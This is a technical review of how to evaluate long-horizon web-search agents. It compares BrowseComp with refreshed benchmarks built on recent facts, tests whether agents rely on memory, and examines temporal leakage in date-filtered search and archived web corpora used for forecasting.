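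Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, compared six agents on the complete BrowseComp-Plus corpus. Three of them use models from the pilot study (GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Some agents tended to settle on a candidate and verify it, while others moved between many ideas, but finding evidence mattered more than either style. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of evidence documents found, though six agents are too few for a precise estimate. When several agents tried the same question, those that retrieved a gold document usually answered correctly, and those that missed it almost never did.

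This result fits ordinary searching, but it doesn't rule out the pilot study's account. An agent that remembers the keeper's name can search for it and retrieve the gold document in one step. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could split the questions by whether the model answers them correctly without tools. If model-originated queries are just as common on the questions it gets wrong without tools, they are weak evidence that it remembered the answer. The tester could also separate queries that name a possible answer from those that only reflect an idea about where to look.

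Starting from a guess is also less worrying if the agent drops it when the evidence contradicts it. Pagadala and colleagues put each model's own wrong answer into the conversation as a confident statement, then supplied passages with the right answer. Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss repeated the wrong answer in no more than 3% of cases, while Nemotron repeated it in 27.5%. When the passages were off-target, however, 82% of the definite answers from the four models repeated the original mistake.

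### Do agents use the evidence they find?

The pilot study reports that agents used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved, from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers counted a retrieval as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds.

Liu and colleagues report very different results for GLM 5.1. It answered 74.1% of questions correctly, and it had retrieved at least one gold document in somewhat less than half of its failures. If it also retrieved a gold document before nearly all its correct answers, it succeeded on about 86% to 89% of the questions for which it found one.

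Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The pilot study counts retrievals, and a question has about six evidence documents on average. An agent may find the same page several times, or find four pages that confirm what it already knows, and need to mention only one. The three-round limit also excludes evidence that becomes useful later.

Some useful pages don't support the final answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) points out that a page can help by supplying the term that makes the next query work. A lighthouse's history, for example, might omit the keeper's name but mention the society that holds the staff records. A measure that counts only pages supporting the answer misses these pages. A better test would remove one retrieved page at a time, rerun the agent from the point where it retrieved that page, and see whether the outcome changes.

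Agents sometimes fail to use good evidence. When Pagadala and colleagues placed a gold document at the top of the first list of results, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. When the researchers instead put the decisive passage in the agent's instructions, Qwen3.5's accuracy was 51 points higher than with an unhelpful passage, but Nemotron's was only 22 points higher. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and gave no answer.

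### Handing over all the evidence

An oracle test takes away the work of searching and leaves the reading and reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave two models all the labeled evidence for each BrowseComp-Plus question:

| Model | Searching with BM25 | Searching with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

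GPT-4.1 answered all but 6.5% of the questions when given the right pages, so most of its failures with the search tool came from not finding them. Human reviewers checked the questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the pages contained enough evidence to answer them. Qwen3-32B failed about 6% of the questions because the documents were too long to fit in its context window.

GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 25 points when both used the better retriever, but by only 10 when both were given the evidence in the oracle test. About 15 points of the lead therefore came from searching. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, so it had little chance of finding six supporting pages.

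A model's memory still affects an ordinary oracle test, because the model may recognize an answer without reading the pages closely. Pagadala and colleagues largely avoid this by using only questions that each model first got wrong. With passages that contained the answer and no misleading hint, Gemma answered 96.5% correctly, gpt-oss 94.9%, Qwen3.5 93.7% and Nemotron 73.2%. So three of the four models hardly needed prior knowledge once they had the right passages.

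Oracle tests make reading easier than it is in a real search, where the useful pages are mixed with others. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested recent models on long documents with charts and tables, giving them either the exact pages needed (gold pages) or pages chosen by a retriever. Every model did worse with the retrieved pages. For the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, the gap was small when the retrieved pages included all the gold pages. The Gemini models still did much worse in that case, often citing the correct page but taking the wrong value from it.

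A later model can also exceed the oracle score by searching. GPT-5.4 reached 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus this way, slightly more than GPT-4.1 had scored when given all the evidence.

### Changing the facts

When the answer in the pages matches the one a model remembers, an oracle test can't show which the model used. An altered-fact test makes the two answers differ. In the lighthouse example, a tester would replace the keeper's name with an invented one in every supporting page. An agent that gives the invented name followed the pages, and one that gives the original name probably relied on memory.

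*FIDES* (2026), which presents a method for making models follow retrieved text, used this kind of test on 8,000 questions from each of two older benchmarks, PopQA and TriviaQA. The researchers chose questions that models strongly remembered answers to, then edited the accompanying passages to contradict those answers. Each model received a fixed passage, so differences in retrieval could not affect the result. They also used 8,000 questions with unedited passages to check how the method performed when the text agreed with the model's memory.

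A model may be right to reject an altered passage if it contradicts everything else the model has learned. *BlindToChange* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that models accepted new information more often when researchers used real corrective documents instead of artificial edits. Models were less likely to accept it when their old, wrong answer also appeared in the text.

Search agents complicate this test because they can find pages that the tester forgot to change. If one old staff list still has the keeper's real name, an agent may give that name because it read the list. The tester has to change every page that states the fact, and should check the agent's log for the original name before treating that answer as a sign of memory.

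## Do scores hold up on questions about recent events?

A refreshed benchmark periodically replaces its questions with new ones about recent facts, which a model is unlikely to have learned in training. If agents rely heavily on memory for their BrowseComp scores, they should do worse on such questions. They score far lower on most refreshed sets, but these sets also differ from BrowseComp in other ways, so memory is only one possible reason.

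The table compares the four main sets. The LiveSearchBench figures come from small models with at most 14 billion parameters, so its best score isn't comparable with the others.

| Benchmark | Where the new facts come from | Who writes the questions | Best score with search | Scores without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNewsBench | Widely reported news | GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 3.5% to 21.5% |
| LiveSearchBench (2025 batch) | New entries in Wikidata | A program | 28.4% | 2.8% to 7.1% |
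| LiveBrowseComp | Mostly obscure records in six databases | People | 43.2% | Under 2% |
| EvoBrowseComp (English half) | Web pages from 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.2% | 0.0% to 9.0% |

### FreshQA and RealTimeQA

RealTimeQA, one of two older data sets that also test current facts, regularly publishes new questions from quizzes on news websites. According to Zhang and colleagues, each release has only about ten questions. With ten questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points either way.

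FreshQA has 600 fixed questions, and its maintainers update the answers. A question about who runs a company, for example, would get a new answer when the chief executive changes. Many of the answers change slowly, so a model can often answer from memory. When Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro without internet access, it answered 74.3% of FreshQA correctly, and 46.8% of the 154 questions whose answers change fastest.

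*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the same questions and updates the answers, but uses questions for which search results conflict or don't help. Gemini 3 Pro still answered 46.5% of 254 of these questions without internet access. Updating the answers is therefore not enough to keep memory out of the score, and the newer benchmarks replace the questions too.

### LiveNewsBench

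Zhang and colleagues designed LiveNewsBench to let them replace its questions every quarter with little human work. A program takes events from Wikipedia's archive of current events and searches about 100 approved news outlets for articles about each one, finding 5.3 on average. GPT-5.1 reads the articles and writes a question and its answer, which must draw on facts from more than one article. The model then answers the question again from the same articles, and the program drops the question if the two answers disagree.

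The first release has about 1,100 questions. The 340 about events in November and December 2025 form the test set, and the older ones are for training and validation. One researcher reviewed test questions until 200 had passed, rejecting about 15%. A second person checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with 92%.

DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking scored 84.5% on the checked questions when limited to five searches and five page visits, and 10.0% without search. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% using OpenAI's own search service. So agents can answer questions about events that aren't in their models' training data, at least when many newspapers have covered them.

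The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% in the researchers' own framework but 40.0% through Anthropic's search service.

Zhang and colleagues also ran six models on all 340 test questions and found the same ranking as on the 200 checked ones. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the 340 include the 200. By subtraction, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 73% on the other 140 questions and GPT-5.2 about 69%, the reverse of their order in both rankings. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the reversal shows that the matching rankings are weak evidence that the unchecked questions are as good as the checked ones.

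### LiveSearchBench

Wikidata is a public database that stores facts as triples, such as (ICLR 2026, country, Brazil) for a machine-learning conference. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* describes a program that compares two copies of the database from different months and picks out the triples that are new or have changed. It then writes questions at three levels:

- **Level 1** asks for one fact, such as the country where ICLR 2026 will take place.
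- **Level 2** gives several conditions that only one answer satisfies, such as three clubs that a footballer has played for.
- **Level 3** makes a condition vaguer, for example by replacing the club Al Nassr with "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds another step.

The program queries the database to confirm that each question has exactly one answer. But some new triples record old facts that Wikidata's editors hadn't entered before, such as a 19th-century painter's birthplace, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data.

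The same program can also make questions from older copies of the database. The researchers made 300 questions from changes between September and December 2021 and 300 from changes between May and August 2025. The table shows the results for the largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over the three levels.

| Method | 2021 questions | 2025 questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.9% | 7.0% | 13.9 points |
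| Standard retrieval | 52.8% | 26.6% | 26.2 points |
| Search-R1, a version trained to search | 54.8% | 28.4% | 26.4 points |

The model scored about 14 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the older ones without search, and 26 points lower with it. Failure to recall answers from memory can directly explain at most 14 of those 26 points, so the other 12 must have another cause. Search results may be poorer for new facts, the 2025 questions may be harder, or the model's background knowledge may have helped it write better queries for the older questions. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* acknowledges that the two batches may differ in difficulty by chance.

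### LiveBrowseComp

LiveBrowseComp is the closest of the four to BrowseComp in style. Its 335 questions start from records in six databases, which cover world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Filters remove events whose main facts were available more than 90 days before the benchmark was built, events that are too well known, and answers that might still change, such as a film's box-office total.

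For news, a language model rated each article by its audience, the fame of the people or organizations in it, and its effect on society. The researchers kept only articles in the middle of the scale, about 1,000 of roughly 459,000. For films, they favored titles with few votes and no box-office revenue.

At least one clue in each question must depend on a fact from the 90-day window, but the answer can be older. The answer to one question is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. The writer described its theme of searching for a home and its two production companies, one named after a budgeting method from the 1970s, then asked for the title. Another question leads from a software vulnerability published in 2026 to one in an email marketing tool, and its answer is the year 2020.

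Each question then had to pass three checks. First, reviewers confirmed that the cited pages supported the answer, and looked for other valid answers among those that four AI models had proposed in eight attempts each. Second, three people tried to solve the question, and the researchers dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Third, reviewers searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and rejected the question if they found replacements for all of them.

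Without search tools, all the models scored below 2%, or fewer than seven questions. With search, their avg@4 ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* reports a fall of roughly 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp, but the paper's own results give a wider range, from 13.8 to 35.8 points:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
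| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

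The researchers also asked people to solve questions from both benchmarks, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions. The agents averaged 64% on BrowseComp, about twice the human rate, but only 36% on LiveBrowseComp.

### EvoBrowseComp

In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced human question writers with three cooperating agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The agents produced 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese.

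The first agent starts with a person, organization or event recently in the news, gathers facts about it from the web and drafts a question. The second checks the recent facts against other sources and removes older facts that are too well known. The third draws the question as a graph, with people, things and their attributes as points and the reasoning steps as lines between them. It looks for clues that don't help reach the answer and for shortcuts to it, then tells the first agent what to change. This cycle runs at least five times. A question may include older clues, but its answer must depend on information that became known on or after January 1, 2026.

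People checked half of the questions. The evidence was entirely correct for 94.2% of these, and 90.8% were clear and matched their evidence. Only 87.8% passed every check, so even a perfect agent might score only about 88%. In a separate test, people solved 22% of the questions within a two-hour limit.

The table shows results for four of the 12 models tested.

| Model | With tools, English | With tools, Chinese | No tools, English | No tools, Chinese |
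|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.2% | 38.3% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.8% | 36.8% | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 34.5% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.0% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 10.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 84% on BrowseComp in Anthropic's tests, but that run used different software and looser limits. Wang and colleagues allowed only 40 tool calls per question, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the newer facts.

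The scores without tools are low but not zero. The public web data used to train Claude Opus 4.6 end in May 2025, so it probably got its 6.0% mostly by inference and guesswork. Although DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from 2025, it did better without tools than every model except Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions, and may have favored answers that it would guess.

### Do the rankings change?

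*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that a model's rank on BrowseComp no longer reliably predicts its rank on new questions. It bases this partly on Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the 11 models in the table above, Σd² is 50, which gives ρ = 1 − 300/1,320, or 0.77. The paper reports 0.74.

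Half of the 50 comes from one model, DeepSeek V3.2, which rises from 11th place to sixth. Without it, the correlation is 0.92. The 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95 with all 11 models and 0.6 to 0.98 with the other ten. These intervals are approximate, partly because they treat the models as independent, although several come from the same company.

The paper compares its result with a correlation of 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, two benchmarks with fixed questions. Without DeepSeek V3.2, that correlation is 0.86, slightly below the 0.92 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. So for the other ten models, BrowseComp scores predict the models' ranking on new questions about as well as their ranking on another fixed set.

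DeepSeek V3.2's BrowseComp score is also open to some doubt. *LiveBrowseComp* says that all its models ran in the same software, and it gives this model 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH. Wang and colleagues give the same two figures and say that they took their scores for these older benchmarks from developers' reports. The match suggests that the two scores in *LiveBrowseComp* may also have come from DeepSeek's own tests. If so, part of the model's rise could come from the change of software.

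The paper's claim that the gaps between models shrink has the same weakness. Among the seven open models, the gap between best and worst falls from 16.6 points on BrowseComp to 10.3 on LiveBrowseComp. Without DeepSeek V3.2, the gap grows slightly, from 9.0 to 10.3 points.

Small changes in rank mean little, because the top four models are within 3.2 points of each other. With 335 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of up to about five points either way.

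The two refreshed benchmarks also disagree with each other. They have four models in common, and rank them in exactly opposite orders:

| Model | LiveBrowseComp | EvoBrowseComp (English) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.6% | 23.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.7% | 31.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 28.5% | 39.2% |

Four models would land in reverse order by chance only one time in 24, and the different test limits are a likely explanation for the reversal. LiveBrowseComp allowed 250 steps per question, while Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls and half as much text in the model's context. They found that the DeepSeek V4 models often ran out of calls. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%.

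That change of setting moved the score by 18 points, more than the 15 points between the best and worst models on LiveBrowseComp. Rankings on refreshed benchmarks therefore depend heavily on how the tester runs the agents, so a change in rank isn't good evidence that a model had been relying on memory.

### Why do the scores fall?

Memory probably explains part of the fall. Without search, models can answer many BrowseComp questions but almost no LiveBrowseComp questions. *LiveBrowseComp* also reports that agents solve a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few turns, but solve few of the new questions that quickly. An agent would finish quickly if it already suspected the answer, but also if it found a leaked copy of the answer or a newer page that puts all the clues together. Both of those finds are more likely for a benchmark that has been public for a year.

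If memory were the main cause, scores should have fallen most for the models that knew the most BrowseComp answers. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that they did, but its figures barely support this. MiniMax M2.5 could answer nearly twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions without search as GLM 5.1, yet its score fell slightly less on the new questions (32.4 points, compared with 34.1). Across the six models with both figures, the correlation between score without search and size of fall is only about 0.3, and with so few models even that could be chance.

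#### Fewer pages about new facts

A new fact has had less time to spread across the web, and search engines may not yet have indexed the pages that mention it. LiveSearchBench gives the best evidence for this. Level 1 questions ask for a single fact and should be the easiest. The two larger models' average score at Level 1 fell from 49.5% on the 2021 questions to 18.8% on the 2025 questions, while their Level 2 average fell from 34.6% to 21.0%.

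*LIVESEARCHBENCH* suggests that the newer Level 1 questions often concern rare or new entities that search engines cover poorly. The extra conditions in a Level 2 question give the agent more to search for. A later version, *An Automated Pipeline for Provably Retrieval-Dependent Benchmark Construction over Dynamic Knowledge*, also gave models the correct evidence directly. It concludes that models failed single-fact questions because search coverage was poor, but that they often reasoned incorrectly on questions with several conditions even when they had the evidence.

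Facts that change bring another difficulty, because old pages still show the old answer. Pham and colleagues grouped their questions by the year in which the answer last changed. With search, OpenAI's o3 answered 45.9% of questions correctly when the last change was before 2024, 15.4% when it was in 2024 and 14.5% when it was in 2025. The model's training cut-off was May 2024, so memory could explain much of the drop. But the later groups also contain more questions whose answers change often, and an agent that searches for these may find several out-of-date answers.

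#### Obscure facts

High scores on LiveNewsBench suggest that recency alone is not a great obstacle. Its questions are also easier than LiveBrowseComp's, because they cover events that many newspapers reported, while LiveBrowseComp's were deliberately chosen to cover events that few people noticed.

LiveBrowseComp filtered each subject differently, so comparing subjects gives a rough idea of how much obscurity matters. The film filter favored titles that few people had rated, while the sports filter gave extra points to finals and to matches with more than 50,000 spectators. Averaged over the 11 models, agents solved about 47% of the sports questions and 36% of the film questions. The subjects differ in other ways too, and the sports scores vary so much between models that the category is probably small.

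People solved about as many questions on both benchmarks, which suggests that neither is harder in general. But one could still be harder for agents. People can use any search engine and open pages in an ordinary browser, whereas the agents all used one search service and one page reader. According to the paper, scores may partly depend on what that service covers. A better comparison would add questions about equally obscure films and games from, say, 2019, written by the same people and run with the same tools.

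#### Questions chosen because models fail them

Some benchmarks remove questions that current models can solve, which lowers those models' scores however well they search. For the hardest part of their benchmark, Pham and colleagues kept only the 111 questions that five models failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-4.1 was one of the five, so its score of 0% there was guaranteed.

EvoBrowseComp uses a much weaker filter. Wang and colleagues gave each question to six models and discarded it only if all six answered correctly. They later tested most of these models, each of which would have gained a point from every discarded question. The Claude models weren't part of the filter, so it may have lowered their scores less. We can't tell how much this matters, because the paper doesn't report how many questions the filter removed.

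LiveBrowseComp used people to screen its questions for difficulty and did not filter out the ones models could solve, so such filtering can't explain its low scores.

### How refreshed questions age

A refreshed benchmark, like any other, starts to go stale once its questions are public. LiveBrowseComp and EvoBrowseComp depend on facts from the first months of 2026. Claude Opus 5's training cut-off is May 2026, so it could have trained on pages about nearly all of those facts. The score of under 2% without search applies only to the models in the original test, so testers need to repeat the check for each newer model.

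Even without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude Opus 4.6 on EvoBrowseComp by 3.0 points in English (about 12 questions) and 5.2 points in Chinese (about 21 questions). The newer model's training data may cover more of early 2026, or the model may be better at guessing.

Both benchmarks are also free to download from Hugging Face, so agents can find the questions and answers while searching. Pham and colleagues warn that they can't stop agents from opening the pages that host their data set. On its hardest questions, o3 scored 14.4% with search, and GPT-5, which they tested after the release, scored 43.2%. Leaks may have contributed to the gap, but GPT-5 also scored 15.3% without search. Its training cut-off was September 2024, before the benchmark came out, so training on the released questions can't explain the score without search. The filter had removed questions that other models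 could solve, so a newer model with different strengths had an advantage from the start.

Plans for keeping refreshed benchmarks current vary. Zhang and colleagues promise a new test set each quarter, built from the previous two months of news. If they keep to this, the oldest facts will be about five months old when the next set replaces them. They have committed to providing the human-checked questions for at least two years, depending on interest. They also publish older questions as training data, which helps developers but may let them tune agents to this style of question.

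Wang and colleagues plan to renew EvoBrowseComp once a year. They will run the best available models without tools, remove the questions that most of the models answer correctly, and generate new ones. Many models released between renewals will have training data more recent than the questions. Removing the questions also partly guarantees low scores without tools, at least for the models used to filter them.

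*BlindToChange* tests whether agents notice that someone has died or left office. Its events start in February 2026 because the newest training cut-off among its models was January 2026. It also checks each agent's knowledge separately. For indirect questions, which ask for a shortlist of suitable people, the researchers first ask each agent three times without search. They keep a question for that agent only if it each time recommends the person who has died or left office. This is good evidence that the agent doesn't already know about the change, but it means that agents face different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare.

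### What it costs to keep questions new

The cost of new questions depends mainly on how hard they are and on whether people write them.

| Benchmark | Reported cost | Cost per question | Planned renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNewsBench | About $700 per release | About $0.63 | Every quarter |
| EvoBrowseComp | About 40,000 GPU hours | 50 GPU hours | Every year |
| SealQA | Eight months of work by six researchers | More than an hour of their time | Answers only |
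| LiveBrowseComp | Staff paid about $9.60 an hour | At least 1.5 hours for the difficulty check alone | No schedule given |

Wang and colleagues call their method a cheap way to refresh a benchmark because it needs no human writers, but they also give its high cost as a reason to refresh only once a year. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU hour, the 800 questions would have cost about $40,000, or $50 each.

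LiveBrowseComp keeps a question only after three people have spent a total of 1.5 hours failing to solve it. For 335 questions, this comes to about 500 hours, or $4,800, not counting the cost of writing questions, the other checks and the rejected questions.

The cheapest method therefore produces questions about well-covered news, on which several agents already score above 80%. Harder questions make it easier to tell the best agents apart, but they cost far more to replace and so will probably stay in use for longer. Testers also have to pay to rerun older agents each time they replace the questions, as they do when they move to a new corpus, to keep scores comparable.

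## Can an agent be confined to the web of a past date?

If an agent could search the web as it stood the day before BrowseComp's release, a tester could repeat a run years later against the same evidence. The agent could still reach pages that have since disappeared, but it wouldn't find copies of the test or newer pages that put all the clues together.

Most research on confining agents to the web of a past date comes from forecasting. To test forecasts without waiting, researchers ask about events with known outcomes and try to limit the agent to pages from before a chosen date. Any later information that reaches the agent is called temporal leakage. Such leaks are easy to spot with forecasting questions, because no page could report the outcome before it happened.

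### How well do date filters work?

The simplest method is the search engine's date filter. Google, for example, lets users add "before:" and a date to a query. Han and colleagues used a date limit when they looked for leaks posted after a benchmark's release.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. The researchers took resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and set the filter to the day each question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question, and the researchers downloaded up to about 100 of the resulting pages. They then gave a second model, gpt-oss-120b, the outcome and had it grade how much each page revealed about it.

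| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions audited | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with major later information on at least one page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the answer itself on at least one page | 41.0% | 54.8% |

People graded 134 of the pages as a check and agreed with the model on 76%. Most disagreements were between neighboring grades.

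The researchers measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so an 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with pages that contained no later information (lower is better), so the clean pages hardly helped. With only the pages that leaked major information or the answer, it scored 0.108 (the paper's abstract gives 0.10). The experiment used only questions for which at least one page gave the answer, so the average effect of leaks over all questions would be smaller. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts,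 and may have misread some pages the same way both times.

An agent that reads far fewer than 100 pages per question can still encounter leaks. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results for prediction-market questions in September 2026, while the questions were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated two of the queries for each of 60 questions with the date filter on, getting 12 to 16 results per question. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from each set of results.

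| Results | Results with later information | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while the question was open | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered by date afterwards | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered by date afterwards | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google), filtered by date afterwards | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

The results recorded in advance can't contain later information. Their 3% and 10% come mostly from facts that were already public and from mistakes by the model that checked for leaks, so the other rows probably include some false alarms. Even so, Exa's filter seems to have been useless for these questions, since the share with the outcome nearly stated was 90% without it.

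These leaks appeared within about two months. Most of the questions concerned sports and culture, where pages with final scores appear quickly, so other subjects may leak more slowly. El Lahib and colleagues found that leakage grows with time. For 2021 dates, 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 dates. A date filter doesn't give a repeatable test, because the same filter lets through more later information each year.

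### How later information gets past the filter

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens.

Website owners update pages without changing the address or the original date. One question opened in November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, to which its owners had added launches through 2023. Some pages change every day. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Yahoo Finance page of past share prices, which keeps its old date in the search index while its table grows.

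Boxes of related content add new headlines to old articles. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Sometimes a page leaks the answer by omission. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.

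Finally, a page's stated date can be wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A tester who checks the pages' stated dates would miss this leak too.

Many pages have no date. In Tao and colleagues' collection, only 36.8% of the documents had one, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day the researchers retrieved the page. Excluding undated pages would therefore remove most of the collection, but keeping them lets in information from after the cutoff date.

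### Old pages in today's order

Later events can also influence which old pages an agent sees. Even if an agent limits its search to pages from 2018, the search engine ranks them with its current software, which may favor pages that became important later.

For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although the institute became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on the Electoral College, which would have been an odd result before the attack on the US Capitol on that date in 2021. The researchers treat these cases as strong hints, not proof, that later events influence the rankings, because they had no copy of the older rankings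 to compare.

Ranking bias could affect the lighthouse question too. If a film made the keeper famous in 2026, pages about him might rise to the top of a search restricted to 2024, making the question easier even though the pages hadn't changed.

Screening individual pages can't fix this, because each page does predate the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple word-matching formula or with an older model that learned nothing from later events, but they warn that either might make the search much worse.

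### Archives of pages captured before the date

A time-stamped corpus is a stored set of documents, each with a known capture date. If a crawler saved a page on June 3, everything in the saved copy was public by June 3, even if the page shows a different date. A tester can therefore choose a date and hide every document captured after it.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an archive of 18.8 million news articles from CC-News, a continuous crawl of news sites. Their search tool removes articles published after a chosen date before it ranks the rest. Forecasts made with access to the archive improved as that date moved closer to the outcome, while forecasts made without it did not, so the archive seems to contain useful new evidence at each later date.

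But Ye and colleagues date each article by the publication or modification date in its page data and use the crawl date only when those are missing. Suppose a newspaper publishes a story on March 1, adds the outcome on March 10 without recording the change, and the crawler saves it on March 12. An agent confined to March 1 would then see the updated story. Using the crawl date would prevent this but would also hide the original story for 11 days.

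Stored pages can also come from a broader search of the web. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 89 research tasks and a search tool, RetroSearch, that returns only saved pages. The typical number of saved pages per task ranged from about 10,000 for checking a claim to 111,000 for gathering evidence. Agents did about as well with RetroSearch as on the live web, which suggests that using a large archive doesn't have to make a task much harder.

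The company behind it, FutureSearch, now has a forecasting benchmark with 2,386 questions and a frozen web corpus. An earlier edition ranked pages using live Google results, then dropped those that weren't in the archive. This kept later text away from the agent but left the ranking bias in place.

### Half archive, half screened web

In October 2026, a benchmark called FABENCH combined an archive with live search. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked agents 287 questions as if the date were July 1, 2026. Their archive has about 20.1 million news captures and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date.

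When an agent asks for ten results, the software reserves five slots for the archive and up to five for the live web. It searches the archive with BM25, using word statistics only from documents captured before the date. For the web slots, it sends the query to Google with a date filter and downloads the pages. A language model then removes menus and related-article boxes and judges whether the remaining text was public before July 1. If the model finds later information or can't tell, the agent never sees the page, and its slot stays empty. In a sample of runs, 91% of the archive slots and 66% of the web slots were filled.

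This model is given neither the question nor the answer. Chai and colleagues' Time Machine also screens the live web, but its filter is given the answer and removes pages that strongly hint at it. The filter once removed a forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast was right. Such a filter leaves wrong forecasts in place, which can bias an agent toward wrong answers.

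Chai and colleagues report that their filter lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points on 61 questions. Some of that drop may have occurred because the filter also removed legitimate pages. They also found a correlation of 0.92 between scores with the filter and scores on live forecasts, but the 11 data points come from only five systems, four of which use the same model. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that scores with the filter would rank a wider range of models correctly.

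### How much still leaks?

In FABENCH's runs with screened web search alone, the reviewing model rejected 16.0% of 302,561 pages for containing later information. That is close to the 17% of filtered Google results that leaked in Tao and colleagues' test.

To check what the quick review missed, Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of the pages. The quick review had passed 14 pages (0.5%) that the slower one judged to contain later information. The true rate may be higher, since both reviews could miss the same leaks and the researchers report no human check. Even at a rate of 0.5%, an agent that saw 50 screened pages would have about a 22% chance of meeting at least one leak, assuming pages leak independently.

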